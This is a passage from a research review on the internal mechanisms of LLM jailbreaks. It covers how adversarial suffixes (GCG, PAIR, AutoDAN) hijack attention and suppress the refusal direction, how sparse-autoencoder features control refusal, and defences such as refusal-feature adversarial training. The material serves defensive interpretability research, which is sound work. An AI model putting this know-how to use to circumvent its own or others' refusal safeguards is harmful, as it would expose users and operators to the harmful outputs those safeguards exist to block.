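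Patching whole activations can itself disrupt the model's response. When Kwon replaced the activation at the start of a jailbroken response with the average from harmful prompts, the model refused every time. The average from harmless prompts had the same effect, so the refusals didn't depend on whether the prompts were harmful. The patch had broken the continuation, and the model went back to refusing. Disruption alone seems to push these models towards refusal, so it is a less likely explanation when a patch turns a refusal into compliance.

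### The dominance score

Blocking a path is all or nothing, so it is a poor way to compare how strongly different suffixes act. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore calculated a dominance score, which measures how much of the attention output at a template token comes from a given part of the prompt.

The calculation starts from the contribution that position $j$ makes to position $i$ in layer $l$. Leaving out normalisation, it is

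$$c_{i \leftarrow j}^{(l)} = \sum_h a_{ij}^{(l,h)}\, W^{(l,h)} x_j^{(l)}$$

where $a_{ij}^{(l,h)}$ is the weight that attention head $h$ gives to position $j$, $x_j^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at that position, and $W^{(l,h)}$ is the matrix with which the head transforms what it copies. Adding up the contributions from all available positions gives the full attention output, $y_i^{(l)} = \sum_{j \le i} c_{i \leftarrow j}^{(l)}$, which the layer adds to the residual stream at $i$. For a group of positions $G$, such as the suffix, the dominance score is

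$$D_i^{(l)}(G) = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in G} c_{i \leftarrow j}^{(l)}\right) \cdot y_i^{(l)}}{\lVert y_i^{(l)} \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is large when the group's contribution is long and points in the same direction as the full output. Dividing by the squared length of the output makes the scores add up to 1 when the groups cover the whole prompt without overlapping.

Take a single attention head at T5, with vectors of two numbers instead of thousands:

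| Part of the prompt | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.5 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Suffix | 0.4 | (10, 5) | (4, 2) | 0.75 |
| System text and template tokens | 0.1 | (10, 10) | (1, 1) | 0.25 |

The contributions add up to $(4, 4)$, whose squared length is 32. The suffix's score is $(4 \times 4 + 2 \times 4)/32 = 0.75$. The request has the largest attention weight, but its score is 0 because its contribution is perpendicular to the full output. A score is negative when the contribution is at an angle of more than 90 degrees to the output, and the other scores then add up to more than 1.

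The request can score 0 and still push the model towards refusal. Suppose the refusal direction at this layer is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The request then adds $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$ along that direction, which outweighs the suffix's contribution of $-2.4 + 1.6 = -0.8$. This is possible because the dominance score measures how much of the attention output a part of the prompt accounts for, regardless of what that output does later.

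Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominated the attention output at the template tokens to an unusual degree, which they call hijacking. Their study did not examine the MLPs, which also write to the residual stream.

### What the MLPs do with the attention output

That omission matters because most of the refusal signal seems to come from the MLPs. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They read the residual stream before and after each attention and MLP step as if it were the model's final state, and compared the resulting scores for refusal words and compliance words. The change across a step measures how much that step adds to the refusal signal. They then subtracted the average change for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.

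In all 18 instruction-tuned models, the MLPs contributed more to refusal in response to harm than attention did. For six Qwen models with reasoning switched off, the median total contribution at the position just before the answer was 13.94 for the MLPs and −1.47 for attention. But in all 36 models, simple classifiers distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones more accurately using the attention updates than using the MLP updates, especially in early layers.

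Weng and colleagues also tested whether the two steps are connected. They changed attention in earlier layers, which shifted the refusal signal at the end, and then reset the later MLP updates to their original values. This removed much of the shift, considerably more than resetting later attention did. Attention therefore affects refusal largely by changing what the later MLPs receive.

A suffix that dominates the attention output could prevent refusal without adding anything that directly opposes it. It might displace the information about harm that the MLPs respond to, or add information that changes their response. Weng and colleagues found that some jailbreaks had weak signals for both harm and refusal, while others kept a stronger harm signal but still produced less refusal than a correctly refused prompt. A high dominance score is compatible with either pattern.

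### Dominance and universality

The suffixes in Ben-Tov and colleagues' collection varied widely in universality, for no reason that is obvious from the search loss. The researchers found that more universal suffixes tend to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, dominance and universality had a correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 of the model's 26 layers. In Qwen 2.5, the correlation was 0.62.

A plausible reason is that a suffix that supplies most of the attention output leaves the template tokens in a similar state whatever the request is. If that state leads to compliance with one request, it should lead to compliance with many others. This would fit Ball and colleagues' finding that a suffix's success on a new request depends only weakly on how similar that request is to the original.

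The correlation of 0.55 is moderate, though. Dominance at that layer accounts for about 30% of the variation in universality, so some suffixes must dominate strongly without generalising. They may fill the template tokens with information that has little to do with compliance. A third factor could also explain the correlation. For example, a suffix with unusually large activations would score high on dominance and might disrupt refusal for some other reason.

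Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the causal claim by scaling down the strongest 1% of links instead of blocking a whole path. Attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most about two percentage points.

The damping probably didn't reduce jailbreaks by damaging the model generally, because performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. A judge would also record fewer jailbreaks from an incoherent model, but that model's scores on ordinary tasks should have dropped too. The result suggests that these attacks depend on a few very strong links that the model rarely needs otherwise. It doesn't explain the attacks that survived, which may rely on many weaker links or on links that the damping didn't weaken enough.

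Most of the evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, with a replication on Qwen 2.5, and all the suffixes came from GCG. The pattern could be different for a search method that produces readable text, or for a much larger model.

### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

Models give some tokens, called attention sinks, far more attention than their content seems to justify. A sink is often the first token of the sequence, a punctuation mark or a chat-template token. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes also tend to become sinks.

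Weakening the influence of these suffix sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%, though the typical reduction may be much smaller. Strengthening their influence increased attack success. The change in both directions is good evidence that the sinks contribute to the jailbreak and are not just a by-product of unreadable text. The study covered several models and suffix methods, so the hijacking result is less likely to be peculiar to GCG or Gemma.

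A sink could weaken refusal by taking attention away from the request or by adding its own contribution to the residual stream. The paper finds that sink tokens cause changes along the refusal direction that build up from layer to layer and leave the residual stream less aligned with refusal. The −0.8 that the suffix adds along this direction in the table above is an example of such a change. This finding favours the second explanation but doesn't rule out an additional effect from the lost attention to the request.

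The relationship between sinks and the importance of individual suffix tokens is less clear. Punctuation often forms sinks in ordinary text, but Mu and colleagues found that punctuation in jailbreak suffixes tended to get lower weights than words with more meaning. The influential sinks in a suffix may form on other tokens, or nearby tokens may take over a sink's role when it disappears, so removing a single punctuation mark does little harm to the attack.

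### Attention weights during a search and in failed attacks

The dominance score combines attention weights with the vectors that the heads carry. Many studies use the weights alone, which are easier to obtain. *Attention Slipping* (2025) compared attention to the harmful request at the start and end of GCG searches on four models and found that it dropped substantially in all four. In Gemma 2 9B, the median across layers and heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 on the paper's measure.

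This is one of the few internal measurements that cover more than one point in a search. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so added tokens cannot explain the drop. However, the search could produce strings that attract attention without that attention causing compliance. Checking this requires comparing them with suffixes that attract as much attention but fail.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied attention to jailbreak wrappers, which are texts placed around a request. The wrappers received the same amount of attention whether the model complied or refused, so overall attention couldn't explain why some attempts succeeded. But removing selected attention heads reduced compliance, which suggests that a few heads matter and that averaging over all of them hides the difference.

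*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin et al., 2026) found that jailbreak templates suppress some attention heads in early layers, while heads in middle layers keep a strong harm signal. An average across the network could stay the same if some heads lost the signal and others strengthened it.

A part of the prompt can also have a large effect even when it receives little attention. In Kwon's experiment, the forced opening received only about 8% of the attention on average, yet cutting it off restored a substantial number of refusals. Ranking parts of the prompt by attention weight would have placed the opening low.

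### Adversarial text before the request

The main objection to explaining jailbreaks by attention comes from experiments that move the adversarial text. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG searches on five chat models with the adversarial string either before or after the request. Depending on the model, strings placed first succeeded on 10% to 83% of 100 harmful requests, and strings placed last succeeded on 11% to 94%. Neither position was consistently better.

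Eddoubi and colleagues measured how much the reply tokens attended to the request and to the adversarial string in successful attacks. When the string was a suffix, it received more attention than the request in later layers, as earlier studies had reported. When the string came first, the request received more attention at most layers, and the string stood out mainly in earlier ones. Since these attacks also succeeded, someone who examined only the middle and later layers would have wrongly concluded that the string hardly mattered.

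The result doesn't contradict the knockout experiments, because the measurements differ. Eddoubi and colleagues measured raw attention weights from the reply tokens, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions to the template tokens, which also depend on the size and direction of the vectors. As the table of contributions illustrates, a part of the prompt can receive less attention and still supply most of the output.

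Eddoubi and colleagues also averaged the weight over the tokens in each part, which makes the comparison depend on length. Suppose the request has 10 tokens with an average weight of 0.03, and the adversarial string has 20 tokens with an average of 0.02. The request has the higher average, but the string receives more attention in total, 0.4 compared with 0.3.

Even with a better measure, the two positions differ structurally because text before the request can change the activations at every instruction token, while a suffix cannot. The template tokens may then attend almost entirely to the request and still be affected by the adversarial text, because that text has already changed the request's vectors.

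Attention weights from a single layer leave out this indirect influence. For example, if a template token gives 0.8 of its attention to the request and 0.1 to the string in front of it, and half of the information at the request's positions came from the string, then the string's total share is roughly $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, five times its direct weight. The dominance score has the same limitation because it assigns each contribution to the position that the head reads from, regardless of where the information originated.

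The hijacking account is therefore well supported for suffixes but can't be extended to jailbreaks in general. High attention to the request doesn't show that the model is processing it normally, so a detector that looks for a drop in this attention could miss text placed before the request. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend combining attention measurements with internal signals such as refusal directions.

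Knockout could test the indirect route by blocking attention to the adversarial text before the instruction, from the instruction tokens in one run and from the template tokens in another. If only the first block restored refusal, the adversarial text would be working by changing how the model represents the request. Patching at the instruction tokens would also become informative, because the added text would change their activations.

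## What suffixes do to the refusal direction

If a suffix weakens refusal by dominating the information that reaches the template tokens, activation along the refusal direction should fall at those tokens. Arditi and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Qwen 1.8B Chat, using one adversarial suffix and 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and ran 128 harmless requests for comparison. In each run, they measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last token and the refusal direction.

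The similarity was high for the bare requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of the harmless requests. Appending random tokens is therefore not enough to cause the drop.

To find the source of the drop, the researchers projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction, which shows how much the head directly adds to it. The eight heads that added most on harmful requests added much less with the adversarial suffix. They also attended less to the request and more to the suffix than with a random suffix. This measure leaves out the heads' indirect effects through later MLPs. Weng and colleagues found that MLPs write most of the refusal signal, so the eight heads may directly account for only part of the drop.

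One suffix can show that this kind of suppression happens, but not that it is typical. Testing it on 128 requests adds little evidence that it is typical, because every run uses the same suffix. This suffix was also unusually universal, so it may not be representative.

Relying on one model is also a problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared small models that had the same training data and safety training but came from separate pretraining runs. Of 91 handwritten jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs. The figure was 67% when the two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random seed for safety training. If suffixes vary in the same way, some findings from even a thorough study of one model will be specific to its training run.

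### A study of 10,000 suffixes per model

Ball and colleagues looked for the properties that predict whether a suffix found for one request will work on another. Let $\hat{r}$ be the refusal direction scaled to length 1, $a_i$ the activation for request $i$ alone, and $a_{ij}$ the activation for the same request with suffix $j$. Apart from a constant factor, their three quantities are

$$c_i = \hat{r} \cdot a_i, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \hat{r} \cdot a_i - \hat{r} \cdot a_{ij}, \qquad \delta_{ij} = \left\lVert d_{ij} - (\hat{r} \cdot d_{ij})\,\hat{r} \right\rVert$$

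where $d_{ij} = a_{ij} - a_i$ is the whole change that the suffix makes. Refusal connectivity, $c_i$, is how strongly the bare request activates the refusal direction. Suffix push, $\Delta_{ij}$, is how far the suffix lowers that activation. Orthogonal shift, $\delta_{ij}$, is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

Suppose an activation has two dimensions instead of thousands, $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a suffix moves the activation from $(5, 4)$ to $(2, 1)$. The component along $\hat{r}$ starts at 6.2, which is the connectivity, and falls to 2.0, so the push is 4.2. The rest of the change, the orthogonal shift, has a length of 0.6.

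The study took these measurements at what it calls the end-of-instruction token. This token must come after the suffix, because otherwise the push would always be zero.

The four models were Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each one, the researchers fitted logistic regressions to the 990,000 combinations of suffix and new request. The regressions gave each request and each suffix its own baseline success rate, since some requests are easy to jailbreak and some suffixes work on many requests. The table gives the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. "Alone" means the regression contained only that quantity, and "together" means it contained all three quantities and their interactions.

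| Quantity | Regression | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Refusal connectivity | together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Suffix push | alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push | together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
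| Orthogonal shift | together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Push is the most consistent predictor of success. In Qwen, its coefficient of 2.59 multiplies the odds of success by about 13, which would raise a 1% chance to about 12%. In Llama 3.2, it multiplies the odds by 3.6. The researchers also compared the three most and three least successful suffixes in each model. The successful suffixes greatly reduced the similarity to the refusal direction, while the others hardly changed it. The weak suffixes are a better control than random text because they came from the same search.

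Connectivity predicts failure in three of the four models, but in Qwen and Llama 2 only when the regression also includes push. This may be because, at equal push, a request with higher connectivity has more refusal signal left. For example, two requests with connectivities of 6 and 4 end up at 3 and 1 after a push of 3. If requests with high connectivity also tend to get larger pushes, the two effects could cancel out when connectivity is tested alone. The connectivity estimates also come from only 100 requests, however many suffixes the study paired with them.

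Ball and colleagues tested connectivity experimentally by rewording the requests and checking whether versions that activated the refusal direction more were harder to jailbreak. They were, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2, so connectivity accounted for at most about 3% of the variation.

The three quantities and their interactions explained 69% of the variation in success in Qwen, 59% in Llama 2, 50% in Vicuna and 19% in Llama 3.2. Suppression of the refusal direction describes suffix success well in some models but rather poorly in Llama 3.2. When the researchers tried suffixes found on Llama 3.2 on Qwen, the push along Qwen's own refusal direction again predicted success, with a coefficient of 1.34. When they tried Qwen's suffixes on Llama 3.2, they found no significant predictors, probably because so few suffixes worked.

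A language model judged all the replies. A research assistant checked 2,000 of its labels and agreed with 98.65% of them. The judge had marked nearly three quarters of those 2,000 replies as failed jailbreaks, and many of these were presumably plain refusals. This high agreement therefore doesn't conflict with the much poorer results that Schwinn and colleagues found on harder replies.

### The claim that different attacks share one mechanism

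In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that adversarial attacks in general work by removing the refusal direction, which they call the refusal feature. They studied GCG and three attacks that produce readable text: PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request; AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates with a genetic algorithm; and a set of human-written templates.

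In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, successful jailbreaks on average moved activations away from the refusal direction far more than chance would predict. The measure was the change in activations between the original prompt and the jailbreak, averaged for each attack over the requests on which it succeeded. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found a similar pattern with six attacks, which lowered the similarity to the refusal direction by up to 83%.

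In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a small cosine similarity can be well above chance. A change with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the reversed refusal direction would be far above chance, yet three quarters of its squared length would lie in other directions. Averaging over requests also cancels out differences between them. The attacks could therefore share a refusal component and still differ in most other ways.

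Some evidence suggests that different types of jailbreak have different internal signals of success. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed, each time leaving one of ten attack types out of the training data. On the type left out, mean accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. If all the types shared a single signal, the classifiers should have done better, although they may have missed it by relying on features specific to the attacks they were trained on.

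Yu and colleagues also ran a causal test. They kept the jailbreak in the prompt but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for the original harmful requests, $m$:

$$x_{\text{restored}} = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} + m\,\hat{r}$$

Restoring the direction made all four attacks far less successful. The models' scores on general ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, Llama went from 7.24 to 7.07. If those scores are right, restoring the direction doesn't make a model refuse everything. But they are hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' finding that adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests. The paper's table of scores labels the intervention as removal, so the scores may come from an experiment that removed the direction instead of restoring it.

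### Training models to refuse without the direction

If attacks work by removing the refusal direction, a model that can refuse without it should resist them. Yu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the three models to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while removing the direction from the activations about half the time. They recalculated the direction every few steps because training changes it. They also trained the models to answer harmless requests, including 150 from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound alarming.

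The table compares this method with refusal training on the same data without removal. The middle columns show the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful reply, and the last column shows the percentage of XSTest questions the models answered.

| Model and training | No attack | GCG suffix | Direction removed | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
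| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 50.8 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, training with removal | 7.6 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 41.1 | 63.5 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 70.0 | 88.4 |
| Mistral 7B, training with removal | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 7B, original | 28.7 | 61.4 | 92.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 7B, refusal training | 5.1 | 54.7 | 44.2 | 88.4 |
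| Gemma 7B, training with removal | 5.2 | 11.6 | 18.8 | 88.7 |

Ordinary refusal training barely helped against suffixes, but training with removal cut their success by half in Llama and by about three quarters or more in the other two models. Training with removal caused no more needless refusals than ordinary refusal training. But the models had trained on questions from the same set as the test questions, so they might do worse on other kinds of harmless requests.

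Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce these results, and the method has no official code. They instead tested a successor from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which removes the direction at random layers and positions and also trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening. Across five models, it cut GCG's success rate from 17.5–59.5% to 1.5–11.0%. But the share of XSTest questions that the models answered also fell, from 92% to 60% on average and from 98% to 34% in Gemma 2 2B.

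Some of the successor's robustness may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse anything that sounds alarming. *Beyond Surface Alignment* warns that removing the direction too often in training causes excessive refusal. It also reports that the method protects less well against GCG without the harmful openings, so removing the direction can't account for all of the protection.

Latent adversarial training, another defence, gives a reason to doubt the link between the two kinds of robustness. It uses gradients to find changes in the activations that would make a model comply, then trains the model to resist them. Yu and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 9.1% of requests to Llama 3 8B with this training, but removing the refusal direction produced harmful replies to 45.0%. Coalson and Hong found 4.5% and 51.5%, respectively. The model therefore resists suffixes even though its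 refusals still depend heavily on the direction.

One explanation is that latent adversarial training makes the refusal direction harder for text to suppress. If so, suffixes could still work by suppressing that direction in ordinary models, and a defence can succeed without showing how the attack worked. Measuring how far suffixes push activations along the direction before and after this training would test the explanation.

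Coalson and Hong trained models in rounds, each time finding a new refusal direction and removing it along with all the earlier ones. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten resulting directions raised the rate of harmful replies from 0% to only 1%. The rate reached 97% in a version trained with only the latest direction removed.

GCG lowered each of the first five new directions by 10–15%, while PAIR and AutoDAN lowered the first two by 53–58% and the next three by 25–45%. This doesn't fit well with a mechanism that all attacks share equally. But GCG succeeded on only 1% of requests against this model, so its small drops mostly come from suffixes that failed.

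### Cause, side effect or lost attention

The drop in activation along the refusal direction could cause the jailbreak. It could also be a side effect, if the suffix changes the reply through some other mechanism. Or the model may process less of the request, which would weaken the refusal signal along with the rest of the request's representation.

Two findings support a causal role for the refusal direction. Removing it is enough to make many models comply, and restoring it stops attacks that otherwise succeed. Coalson and Hong ran the best-controlled restoration experiment, though their attack scrambled the request and used no suffix. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on a version of Gemma 2 9B and weakened the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction reduced the success rate to 0%. Adding a random vector of the same length left the success rate at 80%, so general disruption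 doesn't explain the result.

Restoring the refusal direction still can't rule out that the suffix lowers it only as a side effect. Adding the direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, so adding enough of it would probably block a jailbreak that worked in some other way. Removing the direction is also inconclusive, because this takes it out at every layer and position, which is more than a suffix does. A fairer test would lower the direction in a bare request by as much as the suffix does, at the same positions and layers. If the model then complied about as often as it does with the suffix, the reduction would be enough to explain the jailbreak.

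The side-effect account gets some support from how models learn to refuse. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that training on the first token of refusals largely explains the resulting refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B. The search loss rewards a different first token, so if the direction mostly reflects how the reply will open, a suffix that suppresses it would partly be doing what the search already optimizes for. Labunets also found that varying the refusal openings in training can make refusal harder to remove, so a suffix's effect on a single direction may depend on how repetitive the model's refusals are.

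Lost attention is consistent with the shift that Arditi and colleagues saw in the eight attention heads they studied. *Attention Slipping* reports that two existing defences worked better the more they restored attention to the harmful part of the request. This account may be compatible with the causal one, because lost attention could reduce activation along the refusal direction, which could then cause the jailbreak.

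The loss can't be complete, however, because a model needs information about a request to carry it out. An earlier experiment also suggests that the loss is selective. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum post that previewed the paper by Arditi and colleagues, describes a 2023 study of Vicuna 13B in which directions for harmfulness still identified harmful requests accurately after jailbreak suffixes had lowered the refusal rate. A general loss of information about the request should have made them less accurate. The result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm and refusal are represented separately, but it counts against general loss only if the measurements came from positions after the suffix, since a suffix can't change the activations at positions before it.

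The knockout experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues don't distinguish between these accounts, because the knockout both removes the suffix's contribution and returns attention to the request. A researcher could separate the two effects by leaving the suffix in place and holding attention to the request at its normal level. If activation along the refusal direction recovered, lost attention would explain the suppression. If activation stayed low, the suffix's own contribution would be enough to suppress it.

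### What the right-angle shifts leave unexplained

Orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. On its own, it predicts success in all four models that Ball and colleagues studied, though barely in Vicuna. When push is added to the regression, the effect of orthogonal shift shrinks in every model except Vicuna, and it becomes negative in Vicuna and Llama 2. A suffix that changes the activations a lot will often change them both along the refusal direction and at right angles to it, so some of the effect found in the regression without push is probably due to push.

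The sign may also change because the study measures only the length of the orthogonal shift, and thousands of directions are orthogonal to any one vector. A suffix that lowers the harm signal could produce an orthogonal shift of the same length as one that only makes the prompt look like computer code. If suffixes in one model tend to move activations in directions that help the jailbreak, while those in another mostly add noise, the coefficients would differ in sign even if the underlying mechanism were the same.

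Some of the shift could involve other refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions at right angles to the difference-in-means direction that also control refusal, and suppressing any of these would appear in the regression as orthogonal shift. Some of the shift may also reflect language or style. Yu and colleagues noticed that suffixes that still worked on Llama after training with removal often led the model to answer in another language or in slang. The harmless instructions used to compute their refusal direction were in ordinary English, so the direction may not capture how the model refuses in other settings.

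Activation patching could test whether the orthogonal shift matters. A researcher would run a request with and without a successful suffix, split the difference in activations at the template tokens into a part along the refusal direction and a part orthogonal to it, and add each part separately to the run without the suffix. If the orthogonal part alone produced compliance, then suffixes can work without directly reducing the activation along the difference-in-means direction at the patched layer. The researcher would also have to measure the activation along that direction in later layers, because the orthogonal part can still reduce it there.

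## The smallest internal changes that restore refusal

Orthogonal shift lumps together everything a suffix changes outside the refusal direction. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into thousands of features, some of which respond to a recognisable subject such as violence or fraud. A researcher can then change one feature at one token and check whether a jailbroken model refuses again.

### From harm features to refusal features

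A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$f = \phi(W x + b), \qquad x \approx c + \sum_k f_k v_k$$

where $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ and $v_k$ is its direction in the residual stream. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, prefer such features to neurons and attention heads, which are harder to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. A language model usually writes a feature's label after reading the texts that activate it most.

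In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for early features that lead to refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the gradient of the layer 15 activation along the refusal direction with respect to the layer 5 activations, and summed it over all prompt tokens. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model answers, the features that best matched the gradient concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Adding the first of these made the model refuse, saying it could not generate sexually explicit content. The features at the other end of the ranking had labels such as social gestures and farewells.

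That study used three handwritten prompts, all close to the border between refusal and compliance. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used requests that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B clearly refuse. In each layer, they took the ten features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction, or 260 candidates across Gemma's 26 layers. They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate affects whether the reply begins with "I" or with the first word of an answer, and kept the top 20. For comparison, they ran the same prompt with the refusal direction removed, so the tokens matched exactly.

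Without the first step, the gradient ranking in Gemma put features for creativity or programming syntax near the top. When features were instead chosen by how much their activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts, intervening on them cut Gemma's accuracy on school maths problems from 62.2% to 23.2%, compared with 60.1% for the two-step choice. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that, in general, the features with the largest differences in activation do not necessarily cause the behaviour.

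Yeo and colleagues tested the chosen features by "clamping" them, or multiplying their activations by a fixed number. A negative number reverses a feature's contribution. Across five strengths in Gemma, the share of harmful replies rose from 29% to a peak of 75%. At that peak, accuracy on science questions had fallen only from 73% to 71%. Setting the features to positive values made both models refuse harmless instructions. Some of this success comes from the design, since every candidate feature already resembled the refusal direction and the researchers tested the features on the same prompts they had used to choose them.

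To separate harm from refusal, Yeo and colleagues selected 20 features for each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were selected for all seven categories. Clamping these shared features led to many more harmful replies than clamping the features specific to a category, even on requests from that category. In Llama, clamping the specific features alone did very little. Yeo and colleagues therefore call the shared features refusal features and the specific ones harm features.

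Clamping the harm features lowered the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, measured at the template tokens, where refusal features are most active. Clamping random sets of features 100 times as large lowered them by only 5% and 19%. Clamping the harm features also reduced the probability of "I" as the first word by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets. This is good evidence that the harm features normally help activate the refusal features.

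The features' names are less certain, because a feature that represents harmfulness in general would also appear in all seven categories, and the study would have counted it as a refusal feature. Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion test would check the names more directly, because it distinguishes a changed judgement of harm from a changed tendency to refuse.

### Which suffix tokens lower the refusal features

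GCG was ineffective against both models, so Yeo and colleagues used a published collection of readable suffixes, such as ones that frame the request as fictional or satirical. They added each suffix one token at a time and measured how far the refusal features fell below their level for the request alone. In one Gemma example, adding the word "fictional" caused a sharp drop. Complete suffixes lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. The tokens with the largest effects were plausible framing words in Gemma but looked noisier in Llama.

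Clamping the harm features lowered the refusal features much less once "fictional" was in the prompt. Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that the word acts on the refusal features in a similar way to clamping the harm features. However, we would expect a smaller effect even if the two acted independently. Suppose clamping alone halves the activation of the refusal features and a suffix alone removes 72% of it. Clamping after the suffix would then halve the remaining 28%, a further drop of 14 percentage points instead of 50.

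The token-by-token measurement also depends on word order. If "fictional" and "satirical" are each enough to suppress the refusal features, the measurement attributes the whole effect to whichever comes first.

### How LOCA searches for changes

Clamping a feature at every token doesn't show where a jailbreak acts, and the features that matter may differ between prompts. In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) amplified features they had found through a single harmful word. The effect was strongest in the middle and late layers of Gemma 2 2B and much weaker on harmless versions of the same prompt. Kumar and Ahuja therefore explain one jailbreak at a time. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that a model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It copies feature values from the refused prompt into the jailbreak, changing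 one feature at one token in each step, until the model refuses.

The prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA first pairs up their tokens. Template tokens are the same in both and pair one to one. For the rest of the user's message, LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the refused request to match the jailbreak's token count. If the request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 40, each request token pairs with four neighbouring jailbreak tokens.

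LOCA measures progress by comparing the probabilities of the first word of the reply. Let $p_t$ be the probability of token $t$ after the refused request and $q_t$ its probability after the jailbreak. The KL divergence between them is

$$K = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Now let $h_i$ be the jailbreak's activation at token $i$ in a chosen layer, $h_i^{\text{ref}}$ the activation at the matching token of the refused request, and $v$ the direction of a feature, scaled to length 1. LOCA estimates how copying that feature would change $K$ as

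$$d(i, v) = \left(v \cdot \frac{\partial K}{\partial h_i}\right)\left(v \cdot (h_i^{\text{ref}} - h_i)\right)$$

The first factor is the slope of $K$ along the feature at that token. The second is the gap between the two prompts in that feature. LOCA picks the token and feature with the most negative estimate and closes the gap by activation patching:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \left(v \cdot (h_i^{\text{ref}} - h_i)\right) v$$

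This leaves everything orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. LOCA then runs the rest of the model, recomputes the gradients, and chooses the next change.

Here is one iteration with invented numbers. Suppose the reply can begin only with "I" or "Sure", and "I" has a probability of 0.99 after the refused request and 0.01 after the jailbreak, so $K$ is 4.5. Three changes look promising:

| Change | Slope | Gap | Estimate | New slope after first patch | New estimate |
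|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a "harmful request" feature at T4 | −2.0 | 1.5 | −3.00 | already patched | none |
| Raise the same feature at T5 | −2.2 | 1.2 | −2.64 | −0.3 | −0.36 |
| Lower a "request for code" feature at a full stop | 1.6 | −1.5 | −2.40 | 1.2 | −1.80 |

LOCA patches T4. $K$ falls to 2.2, short of the estimated drop to 1.5, and "I" has a probability of 0.1. The gaps at the other tokens stay the same because all the patches are in one layer, but the slopes change. T5 now receives the harm signal from T4 through attention in later layers, so raising the feature at T5 would add little. The full stop now has the largest estimated effect. Patching it lowers $K$ to 0.3 and raises the probability of "I" to 0.7, so the reply now opens as a refusal would.

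### Six changes on Llama, more on other models

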